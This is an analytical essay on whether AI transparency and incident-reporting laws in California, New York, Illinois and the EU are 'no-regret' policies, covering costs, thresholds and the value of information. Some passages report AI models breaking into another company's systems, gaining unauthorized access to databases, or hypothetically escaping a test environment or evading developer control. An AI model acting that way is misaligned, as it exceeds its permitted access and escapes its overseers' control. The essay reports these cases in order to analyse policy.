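# Whether AI incident reporting and transparency mandates are no-regret policies

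## What the laws require and what a no-regret policy is

AI transparency mandates are laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to disclose how they manage severe risks, the results of their tests, and what has gone wrong. Incident reporting, the last of these requirements, means telling a designated body about an event in which an AI system caused harm or could have. California enacted the first American law of this kind in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union's 2024 AI Act overlaps with all three state laws.

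People who agree on little else in AI policy often support such duties. A common argument is that they are "no-regret" policies. The phrase comes from climate economics, where it meant steps like saving energy that pay for themselves even if warming turns out mild. Applied to AI, the argument is that nobody will regret requiring a few large companies to document information, whether the technology proves dangerous or ordinary. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, is not an obvious supporter of new regulation, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (John Bailey, 2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

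Whether AI incident reporting and transparency mandates are no-regret policies depends on what a given law makes companies disclose, and to whom. It also depends on what "no-regret" means, which people rarely define.

### Five duties in California's SB 53

The other two states copied most of SB 53's definitions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California bill on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. Three of the law's five duties apply to every frontier developer, and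 the other two apply only to large ones.

The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as the risk that a model will foreseeably and materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The law doesn't cover everyday harms from AI, such as those caused by a biased hiring tool.

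The first duty is to publish a safety framework. A large developer must post on its website an account of how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, covering ten topics that range from the capability thresholds it watches for to the security of its unreleased models. It must review the document every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The statute sets no minimum standard of safety. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) put it in analyzing the bill, developers have only to explain whether and how they manage these risks. But the law also obliges a company to comply with its own framework, so a promise that was voluntary becomes enforceable once it is on the website. (That gives companies a reason to promise little.)

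Second, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller firms must give basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The "system cards" that many companies already publish with their models can serve as the report. In both kinds of public document, a company may black out trade secrets and security-sensitive material. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without exposing that material, and keep the full version for five years.

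The third duty covers companies' internal use of their own models, which often begins before release. A model that writes a company's code or runs its experiments could do damage there too. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they notify the Office in writing of another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential.

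The fourth requirement, incident reporting, applies to all frontier developers, large or not. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require that harm has already happened. A report must include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether internal use was involved, but it doesn't have to analyze the causes.

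The Office may share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the reports are exempt from public-records requests. From January 1, 2027, the Office must give the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

The fifth provision, whistleblower protection, differs from the others because employees make the disclosures instead of the company. The act forbids frontier developers to silence or punish employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law covers other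 staff. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to those who use it.

A separate rule forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading companies. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under this provision.

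### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 keep California's computing and revenue thresholds, its definition of catastrophic risk and its 24-hour rule for imminent danger. The differences below come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

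| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | 2027 and 2028, in stages |
| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
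| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| First aggregate report | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

Two features of the New York law matter more to the question of regret than its shorter deadline. First, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the new office's costs. This requirement is closer to registration than to disclosure. Second, the office can make rules and may consider further reporting requirements, including information after an incident, without a new vote of the legislature, so the burden on developers could be quite different in 2030 from what it is in 2027.

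Illinois also adopted the registration requirement and added an audit requirement. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first American state to require an audit. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and gets access to unredacted documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the findings.

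European law has two separate reporting duties. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, plus any that the EU's AI Office designates. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only three models were above the American threshold in May 2026 and around fifteen were between the two thresholds. Developers often don't disclose how much computation they use, so the true counts are probably higher. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The American statutes mostly require a company to describe its practices in these areas and then follow them.

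A voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail for Article 55. Signatories commit to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment within fifteen. This list of harms is much broader than the American one, although LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds real uncertainty about what the underlying legal duty covers. Under the Code, developers also publish their safety frameworks, at least in summary. The EU protects whistleblowers mainly through its general whistleblower directive, which CSIS considers strict.

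Article 73 covers AI systems in sensitive uses, not frontier models as such. Providers of these "high-risk" systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) page listed August 2026 as the expected start of this duty, but in July 2026 the Union adopted a set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that changed the timetable. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for the main group of high-risk systems as December 2, 2027, and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2028 for others. The amendments postponed the chapter that defines high-risk systems and sets their requirements. Article 73 is in another chapter, so its own date seems not to have changed, but it has little to apply to until the definitions take effect. The amendments also centralize supervision.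 According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office will receive the serious-incident reports on systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model.

In December 2026, the mandates in effect are California's five duties and Europe's Article 55. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates the Article 55 obligations to August 2, 2025. In late October, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* still listed a start date of January 1, 2027 for the New York law. In Illinois, registration begins in 2027 and the framework and audit duties on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

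No federal statute imposes any of the five. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government early access to their models. Several bills would go further, but Congress has passed none of them.

### Three meanings of "no-regret"

For each future we take seriously, let d be the difference a mandate makes, compared with having none. The value of d is positive if the mandate leaves people better off and slightly negative if it only wastes money. "No-regret" could then mean any of three things.

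- Never worse: d is zero or more in every future on the list.
- Positive on every credible forecast: take any reasonable assignment of probabilities to the futures, multiply each d by its probability, and the total is above zero.
- Cheap and reversible: d is never worse than some small loss, and a legislature that changes its mind can undo the effects.

The never-worse reading is the most natural one and the hardest to satisfy. If the futures considered include one in which AI turns out harmless, every hour a compliance officer spent on reports was a loss in that future, so the mandate fails the test. Defenders who use the phrase this way are presumably treating small costs as zero. That may be reasonable, but the question then becomes whether the costs are small.

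Under the forecast reading, a no-regret policy can cause losses in some futures, provided that people with different credible views all conclude that gains in other futures outweigh them. The test is stricter when a wider range of views counts as credible. If the range includes the view of someone certain of the harmless future, any mandate with a net cost in that future fails, as it does under never-worse. If only one forecast counts, the test is ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

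Many policy people seem to use "no-regret" to mean roughly that a policy is cheap and reversible. A useless rule can meet this definition because it doesn't require any benefit. LawAI, a legal research institute, uses "radical optionality" for a related aim, policy that preserves flexibility.

The table scores four mandates in three futures, using invented numbers. In the calm future, AI causes no catastrophe and gives no sign of one. In the warning future, smaller failures come before a large one. In the race future, rival developers or states react to each other's progress by cutting corners. Having no mandate scores zero in all three. Credible forecasts put the probability of the warning future between 10 and 40 percent and that of the race future between 5 and 30 percent, with the remainder assigned to the calm future. "Cheap" means a loss of no more than 2.

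| Mandate | Calm | Warning | Race | Never worse? | Positive on every credible forecast? | Cheap and reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential incident report | −1 | +20 | −1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | −4 | +50 | −4 | No | Yes | No |
| Framework that changes nothing | −1 | −1 | −1 | No | No | Yes |
| Published capability score | +1 | +5 | −20 | No | No | No |

The incident report has a positive expected value even on the forecast least favorable to it, which gives the warning future a 10 percent chance: 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1. It would fail for someone who put that chance below about 5 percent. The audit has a similar pattern of possible gains and losses, but they are larger. It also passes on every credible forecast, though it costs too much to count as cheap. The framework that changes nothing is compliance theater and passes only the test that ignores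 benefits.

The published score is hard to classify. It helps in two of the three futures and costs the developer very little to produce, but its expected value depends on how likely each future is. If a forecaster gives the race future a 5 percent chance and the warning future 40 percent, the expected value is about +1.6. If those chances are 30 percent and 10 percent, it is −4.9. Publication also can't be undone, because repealing the mandate stops new scores but rivals have already read the old ones.

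The main disagreement is over the entries in the table. The +20, for instance, stands for the value of information, which is how much a decision improves when the person making it learns something first, so a report that nobody acts on has no such value.

### No worse than what?

The table also compared mandates only with doing nothing, but the alternative is often something else, such as what companies do anyway. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Against that baseline, a duty to publish costs them less and achieves less. Most of the gain would come from firms that were not publishing or were doing it badly, and from making it harder for the others to stop.

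Another alternative is a stronger law. California's legislature passed one in 2024, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. It would have required annual outside audits, the ability to shut a model down, and incident reports within 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The legislature also weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to the Assembly committee, amendments to meet opponents' concerns removed a requirement for audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and narrowed some reportable incidents to those that actually cause harm. The final SB 53 may well be better than no law, but someone who thinks the earlier draft could have survived has grounds for regret.

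New York offers a cleaner example. The version of RAISE that the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments, which became law on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending act repeals the earlier text and replaces it with the disclosure law. The comparison is still uncertain, because without a deal the governor might have vetoed the bill.

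The size of this effect depends on how likely the stronger law was to pass. Suppose that in the warning future the stronger law would be worth +60 and incident reports alone +20, and that passing the weaker law rules out the stronger one. If the stronger law would otherwise have passed with probability q, the weaker law adds 20 − 60q on average in that future. This is zero when q is one in three. If q is higher, the mandate makes the future it was meant for worse on average, even though it would be better than no law.

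Congress may soon face this comparison in practice. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would suspend state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In exchange, frontier developers would face audits twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). That same week, OpenAI proposed writing the three states' laws into federal law and then barring states from legislating in this area (reviewed in Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). A Senate draft from September would also override state laws, but it would add a duty of care and a federal power to block releases (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Each proposal would add federal duties and remove or freeze state ones, so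 "no law" is not the baseline for any of them.

But a weak law does not have to prevent a stronger one. Illinois started from California's template and restored the outside audit that California had dropped. If a modest mandate makes a stricter one more likely later, comparing it with no law understates its value.

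## Why supporters from opposed camps back reporting and disclosure

Disclosure became common ground partly because a stronger law failed. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, legislators in several states shifted their focus from liability toward transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank. About two weeks after the veto, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had disagreed over the bill, published a joint proposal in Time, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Ball was an AI policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, ran the AI Futures Project, which forecasts very rapid and dangerous AI progress.

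Ball and Kokotajlo started from shared ignorance. Forecasts for the next decade ranged from an effect like that of word processing to machines more capable than people, and the best evidence sat inside a few companies that had mostly stopped publishing their research. A badly informed public might pass harmful laws, or pass none when it needed one. They called transparency "lower-downside" than other regulation, which is close to the cheap-and-reversible meaning of "no-regret". They proposed four measures:

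- A developer tells the public when it first observes a major new capability, as its own safety plan defines one. A federal institute could make the announcement without naming the company.
- It publishes the goals and principles it trains its models to follow, so that users can tell intended behavior from unintended.
- It publishes its safety case, meaning its argument for why a model won't cause a catastrophe. No regulator has to approve it.
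- Employees who report violations or extreme risks get the whistleblower protections from the final version of SB 1047.

SB 53 doesn't make developers announce a capability before release or publish a model's training goals.

### Early warning, and evidence before strict rules

The people most worried about catastrophe want to know what happens inside AI companies because they expect the danger to start there. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself in a loop. If so, the most dangerous models could exist for months before any customer uses one, and monitoring released products would catch the danger too late. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argues that when capabilities advance this fast, transparency may be the only way for outsiders to know whether companies are responding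 adequately. As an example of such outside scrutiny, it cites Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses developers' safety work. He pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive expected human-level AI by 2026, but the company had no plan to reach the security such AI would require by then.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from nearly the opposite view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions, and they expect its effects to spread slowly, as those of electricity did. On that view, someone who wants strict rules needs evidence for them, and disclosure is a way to get it. They also have their own reason to want the information, since they have written that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would become more likely if AI started to improve itself.

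In November 2025 both sides signed a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The three forecasters who had written *AI 2027*, a scenario of runaway progress, gave median dates between 2030 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything top human experts can. Narayanan and Kapoor, who had written *AI as Normal Technology*, expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. Despite this disagreement, all five wanted governments to require transparency about safety measures, and wanted independent auditors to evaluate models during and after training. They also backed stronger whistleblower protection and safe harbors, which are legal promises not to penalize outside researchers for testing a model. They thought news of safety incidents should reach the public quickly, and called transparency beneficial "in a variety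 of worldviews".

That is fairly good evidence that the agreement has some content, since the list is specific and the signatories had publicly argued with each other for months. But the essay describes a more demanding law than California's, which has no audit requirement, and it doesn't estimate what any of these duties would cost.

### Disclosure instead of licensing

Free-market writers mostly compare disclosure with requiring government approval before a model is released. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation prefers SB 53 to the "heavy-handed" SB 1047 because it leaves companies free to experiment and lets the state build rules around demonstrated risks. Experts haven't agreed on a standard for dangerous behavior in a model. A licensing agency would have to invent one and could then block a harmless product, whereas an agency that only collects reports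 can wait to set one. Bailey makes a similar argument at AEI and adds that mandated transparency holds developers to their safety commitments.

This support is conditional. Reason worries that large developers will file quarterly summaries even when nothing has changed, burying the useful ones in what it calls "bureaucratic sludge". It also doubts the computing threshold will last. By its figures, the efficiency of training methods has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, in under three years a company could match a model at California's threshold with a quarter of the computing power, and the law would not cover the new model.

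Others in this camp would rather avoid mandates altogether. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner favors voluntary federal testing as an "early alert system", and Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes, with reservations, a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading developers. But after the federal government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable model, the Cato Institute (2026) complained that officials had justified the step with verbal evidence only, and that voluntary testing had become "a licensing system in disguise". These writers consider reporting to the government safe only if it cannot be turned into a licensing requirement, and New York's registration requirement is close to one.

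### Developers that ask for the laws

Anthropic published a proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), two months before California's legislature passed SB 53. The proposal would cover only the largest developers, with possible cutoffs of $100 million in yearly revenue or $1 billion in yearly research or capital spending. These developers would have to publish a safety framework and a summary of their tests, and lying about compliance would be illegal. Anthropic argued that the disclosures could give policymakers the evidence to decide whether further regulation is warranted, and that a law would prevent companies already publishing voluntarily from stopping as their models became more powerful. The proposal's minimum standards don't include incident reporting.

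OpenAI took longer, fighting SB 1047 and not supporting SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It then backed the stricter versions in New York and Illinois. In August 2026, in the last days of the legislative session, it became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53. Two of its models had broken into another company's systems in July without triggering any duty to report. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and expose its confidential information.

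Nathan Calvin, who had followed OpenAI's dealings with SB 53, found the company's claim to have supported the bill "a little funny". He still welcomed the request for regulation, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is new to many policymakers. Miles Brundage, who once ran policy research at OpenAI, noted that less than a year earlier some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws.

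Developers also have commercial motives for supporting these laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes how OpenAI presents the three state laws as the basis of a national standard, a strategy the company calls "reverse federalism". One national standard would be easier to follow than fifty state ones. Critics also suspect large developers of wanting protection from smaller rivals. But the industry is not united. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that other technology companies lobbied hard against the Illinois law and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join them.

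The endorsements suggest that the duties place little burden on the largest developers. They are not evidence that the law works, because a law that changes nothing would also be easy to comply with.

### "Trust but verify"

The fullest rationale for California's approach came from a group of academics whom Newsom asked for advice the month he vetoed SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. It began with the "evidence dilemma", a term from an international panel of scientists. If governments act early on thin evidence, their measures may turn out useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities may leave them too little time to respond. The report proposed that governments start with rules that would produce more evidence, through public disclosure, access for outside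 researchers and reports of harm after release.

Reporting and disclosure would work on the principle of "trust but verify." Developers know the most about their models, so the state relies on their accounts of what they are doing. But developers also have reasons to slant those accounts, so outside evaluators and protected whistleblowers check them. Bommasani and colleagues say transparency is only a means to an end, and often an insufficient one without verification. They think it can help governments buy AI systems sensibly, write better-aimed rules, and direct scarce enforcement effort where it matters. They usually prefer publication to confidential filing, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice a technology's harms.

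Bommasani and colleagues argue that companies won't disclose enough on their own. They cite a 2024 index in which major developers averaged 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for openness about the effects of their models once in use. They also note that tobacco companies suppressed research on smoking and that energy companies knew more about climate change than they told policymakers, though they say they don't mean to suggest that AI developers have the same motives.

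The analogy is also weak because tobacco and energy companies had findings that a disclosure law could have brought out, while AI developers may not, since they don't fully understand their own models. The signatories of the joint essay agree that current models are misaligned, meaning that they don't reliably behave as their developers intend, often in ways that tests miss. A disclosure law makes a company share what it already knows, and it produces new knowledge only if it also makes the company or someone else investigate.

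SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims, since it doesn't require them to hire outside evaluators. Scott Singer, a lead writer of the California report, also led a sequel for Carnegie. That sequel, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), calls SB 53 a critical first step that should not be the last. Singer and his colleagues want California to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also think the evidence has already changed, since models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who worked on both reports, has since joined Anthropic, and Ball, who advised on the sequel, has joined OpenAI.

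### A shared policy or a shared word

In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) ask companies what they should disclose, to whom, and which decisions the disclosure should inform. These questions are just as useful to ask of people who support mandates.

The civil-liberties group CDT (2025) wants public information about ordinary uses of AI as well as extreme risks, so that researchers can study AI's effects and companies can be held accountable for harm. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) that developers confidentially tell the federal government how far they have automated their own research. This would help the government set and revise standards for developers. Kolt, Brass and colleagues, in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose sharing safety-critical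 information with industry and civil society as well as government, partly so that developers can manage their own risks better.

Kokotajlo now wants much more than the 2024 proposal. In an interview by Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, Kokotajlo described a US-China deal to slow AI down, with "total research transparency" as one of its principles. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* discusses who would see algorithmic secrets and who would get real-time access to data centers. Most free-market supporters of SB 53 would presumably oppose this much transparency, and developers that guard their trade secrets could hardly accept it. One argument for going this far, made in *Total research transparency would be nice*, is that outside evaluators must currently justify in advance every piece of information they want to publish.

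The camps therefore agree on a small policy. Most of them would require the largest developers to publish how they manage severe risks, forbid them to lie about it, and protect employees who speak up. Many would also require developers to report serious incidents to a government office. They agree much less about how to respond to those reports. If a developer reported that a model had escaped its test environment and done no damage, Kokotajlo might take that as a reason to slow down, while someone who wants rules built on demonstrated harm might conclude that the safeguards held. Supporters have rarely said in advance which findings would justify which measures.

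In one case, information about an incident led a former opponent, OpenAI, to change its position. But OpenAI disclosed the July break-in voluntarily, so a mandate didn't cause the change.

### What information is worth

The arguments share the idea that people tend to decide better when they know more, which doesn't depend on anyone's forecast. Decision theory makes this precise. Suppose a legislature thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. If it is dangerous and nobody acts, the harm is 100. A precaution costing 20 would prevent all of it.

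With no further information, the precaution costs 20 for certain and doing nothing costs 0.1 × 100 = 10 on average, so the legislature does nothing. With perfect information, it would take the precaution only when the model was dangerous, at an average cost of 0.1 × 20 = 2. Perfect information is worth the difference, 10 − 2 = 8.

Real reports are less reliable. Say a report raises the alarm for half of dangerous models and also, wrongly, for 5 percent of safe ones. The chance of an alarm is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095. After an alarm, the probability of danger is 0.05 / 0.095, or about 53 percent, so the precaution is worth taking. With no alarm it falls to about 5.5 percent, and the legislature does nothing. The average loss is

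0.095 × 20 + 0.05 × 100 = 6.9.

The second term is the harm from the dangerous models that the report missed. Even so, the report is worth 3.1.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average, because the decision-maker can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway.

Information can easily be worth nothing, however. With these error rates, a report changes a person's own decision only if they initially put the danger between about 2.4 and 32 percent. Someone who starts at 1 percent would still think the danger too unlikely to justify the precaution after an alarm, while someone who starts at 50 percent would still think it likely enough to take the precaution without one.

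Such people might still support the mandate, because the legislature makes the decision. The table shows how much the report improves the average outcome as judged by three observers, assuming the legislature itself starts within the range and so follows the report.

| Observer's estimate of danger | If the legislature would otherwise do nothing | If it would otherwise take the precaution |
|---|---|---|
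| 1% | −0.6 | +18.4 |
| 10% | +3.1 | +13.1 |
| 50% | +19.5 | −10.5 |

The worried observer, who puts the risk at 50 percent, hopes a report will prompt the legislature to pass a strict law it would not otherwise pass. The skeptic, who puts the risk at 1 percent, hopes the absence of an alarm will dissuade the legislature from passing one. If everyone knew what the legislature would do without the report, one of them would oppose the mandate. But both gain on average if the chance that it would otherwise act is between about 3 and 65 percent. These numbers are invented, but I suspect similar uncertainty about the legislature keeps the two camps in coalition. That would also explain why support might collapse once a strict law looked either certain or impossible.

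Good's result holds only if there is a single decision-maker who gets the information for free, may ignore it, and interprets it correctly. Each of the main objections to reporting and disclosure mandates is that at least one of these conditions fails.

Many people besides legislators read, write or react to disclosures. Rivals may speed up development when they see a published capability score, and criminals may learn something useful. A company that expects a lawsuit may write a less candid report. Lawmakers may also pass a reporting duty in place of a stronger rule, so the mandate changes which decisions are available.

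Reports also cost money to write and read. The report in the example is worth 3.1, so it would be a net loss if it cost 4. That cost would be a larger share of a small company's revenue.

Freedom to ignore a report matters most when false alarms are common. If the report in the example wrongly flagged 30 percent of safe models, a sensible legislature would disregard it and keep its average loss of 10. A legislature forced by statute or public pressure to respond to every alarm would lose 11.4 on average.

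A report that contains no information can still do damage if it is misinterpreted. Suppose a legislature puts the danger at 25 percent and would therefore accept a loss of 20 to take the precaution. If it reads a long but empty safety framework and concludes that the model is safe, it drops the precaution and its average loss rises to 25. A series of incidents that happened to end harmlessly could mislead it in the same way. If the legislature recognized that the framework was empty, the only added loss would be the cost of producing it.

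## The objection that mandates burden small firms and protect large ones

People who want less regulation object first to the cost. Much of the work of complying with a disclosure law is the same for companies of any size. Someone has to read the statute, write the safety framework and decide within days whether an incident must be reported. A start-up can't spread that expense over billions of dollars in revenue, as a large developer can. If the cost is high enough, the law shields the largest developers from competition, and the public never gets the cheaper or better models that a rival would have built. That loss would occur even if AI never caused serious harm, the case in which defenders of mandates assume the loss would be trivial.

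OpenAI made this argument in August 2025, while it was lobbying against SB 53. "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot," OpenAI (2025) wrote in a post about its letter to Governor Newsom. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to exempt smaller developers from rules that larger ones were better placed to bear, and to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced it would do both, so the proposal would have spared OpenAI as well as the start-ups.

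Critics add that each of the fifty states can write its own version. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology trade association CCIA, compared California's new law with the New York bill then awaiting the governor's decision. It pointed to different incident-reporting deadlines, different casualty thresholds (more than 50 people in California, 100 in New York) and first-offense penalties ten times as high in New York. New York's later amendments closed most of that gap.

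The cost of complying with a patchwork of state laws depends mainly on how much work a company has to redo for each state. If complying in one state costs C, and each additional state adds a share s of that, then complying in n states costs C × [1 + (n − 1)s]. With s at 10 percent, the total is 1.2C for three states and 5.9C for fifty. With s at 50 percent, the total for fifty states is 25.5C. The three existing laws are similar enough that s is probably low for the documents, but New York's fees and Illinois's audit are separate expenses.

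Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also doubts the benefits. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) quotes him on a proposed national incident database. He said that sweeping requirements would be cumbersome, and that disclosure mandates sometimes backfire or fail to produce useful information. But he said a focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities is probably what's needed. SB 53's incident reporting duty is fairly close to that, so his objection applies more to the framework and the quarterly summaries.

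### Who pays, and how much

SB 53 imposes no duties on a company that has never crossed the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations, whatever its revenue. Developers above that threshold have the law's three lighter duties, and only those with more than $500 million in revenue have all five. Epoch AI estimates that three models exceed the threshold, which implies at most three developers, though undisclosed training runs may well add others.

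Few start-ups could afford a training run above the computing threshold. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, before salaries and failed experiments. These are round assumptions, but the true cost would have to be at least ten times lower before an ordinary early-stage team came under the law.

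Neither CCIA's analysis nor OpenAI's letter gives a figure for the cost of compliance, so the table shows what three invented yearly costs would mean for companies of different sizes.

| Yearly fixed cost | Revenue of $500 million | Revenue of $5 billion | Revenue of $50 billion | Share of a $140 million training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.002% | 0.7% |
| $5 million | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 3.6% |
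| $25 million | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 18% |

The critics are right that the burden is unequal: in every row, the company at the revenue line pays a hundred times as large a share of its revenue as the company with $50 billion. But this only affects competition if the cost is large enough to change what the smaller company does. A cost of $1 million almost certainly isn't, though $25 million might well make a company hesitate to train its first frontier model. The last column is a better guide for a young company that has raised a lot of money but may have almost no revenue.

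California's duties are probably among the less expensive mandates for companies that were already publishing system cards and safety frameworks. A company starting from nothing would pay more. Outside audits would add further costs, and CCIA argues that requiring them makes those costs inflexible without improving safety. It notes that Europe's Code lets developers use internal assessments instead.

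A company's compliance costs also jump when it crosses a revenue threshold. If the extra duties cost $5 million a year and a company keeps 20 cents of each additional dollar of sales as profit, it would be better off staying just under $500 million in revenue than growing to anything less than $525 million. That could distort decisions in a slow-growing industry. But a company whose revenue doubles every year passes through that range in under a month, and it has some time to prepare because the threshold is based on the previous calendar year's revenue.

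### Whether the thresholds will hold

Supporters of mandates usually reply that the thresholds exempt start-ups. Critics answer that the exemption will cover fewer companies over time, because the thresholds are a fixed number of operations and computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halved every two years, the $140 million training run would cost about $17 million after six years, and many more companies could afford it.

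Those companies would still be under the revenue threshold, so in California they would take on the three lighter duties and face no civil penalties. Cheaper computing alone doesn't make SB 53 a heavy burden on small firms. The critics' point is stronger in Europe, where Article 55 has no revenue threshold and starts at 10²⁵ operations. On the same assumptions, a run of that size costs about $14 million today.

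Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let equally capable models fall below the computing threshold. The Reason Foundation notes that California's Department of Technology has to recommend changes to the definition every year, but that the legislature may not adopt them. If it does, the natural fix is to lower the threshold, which would bring in smaller companies.

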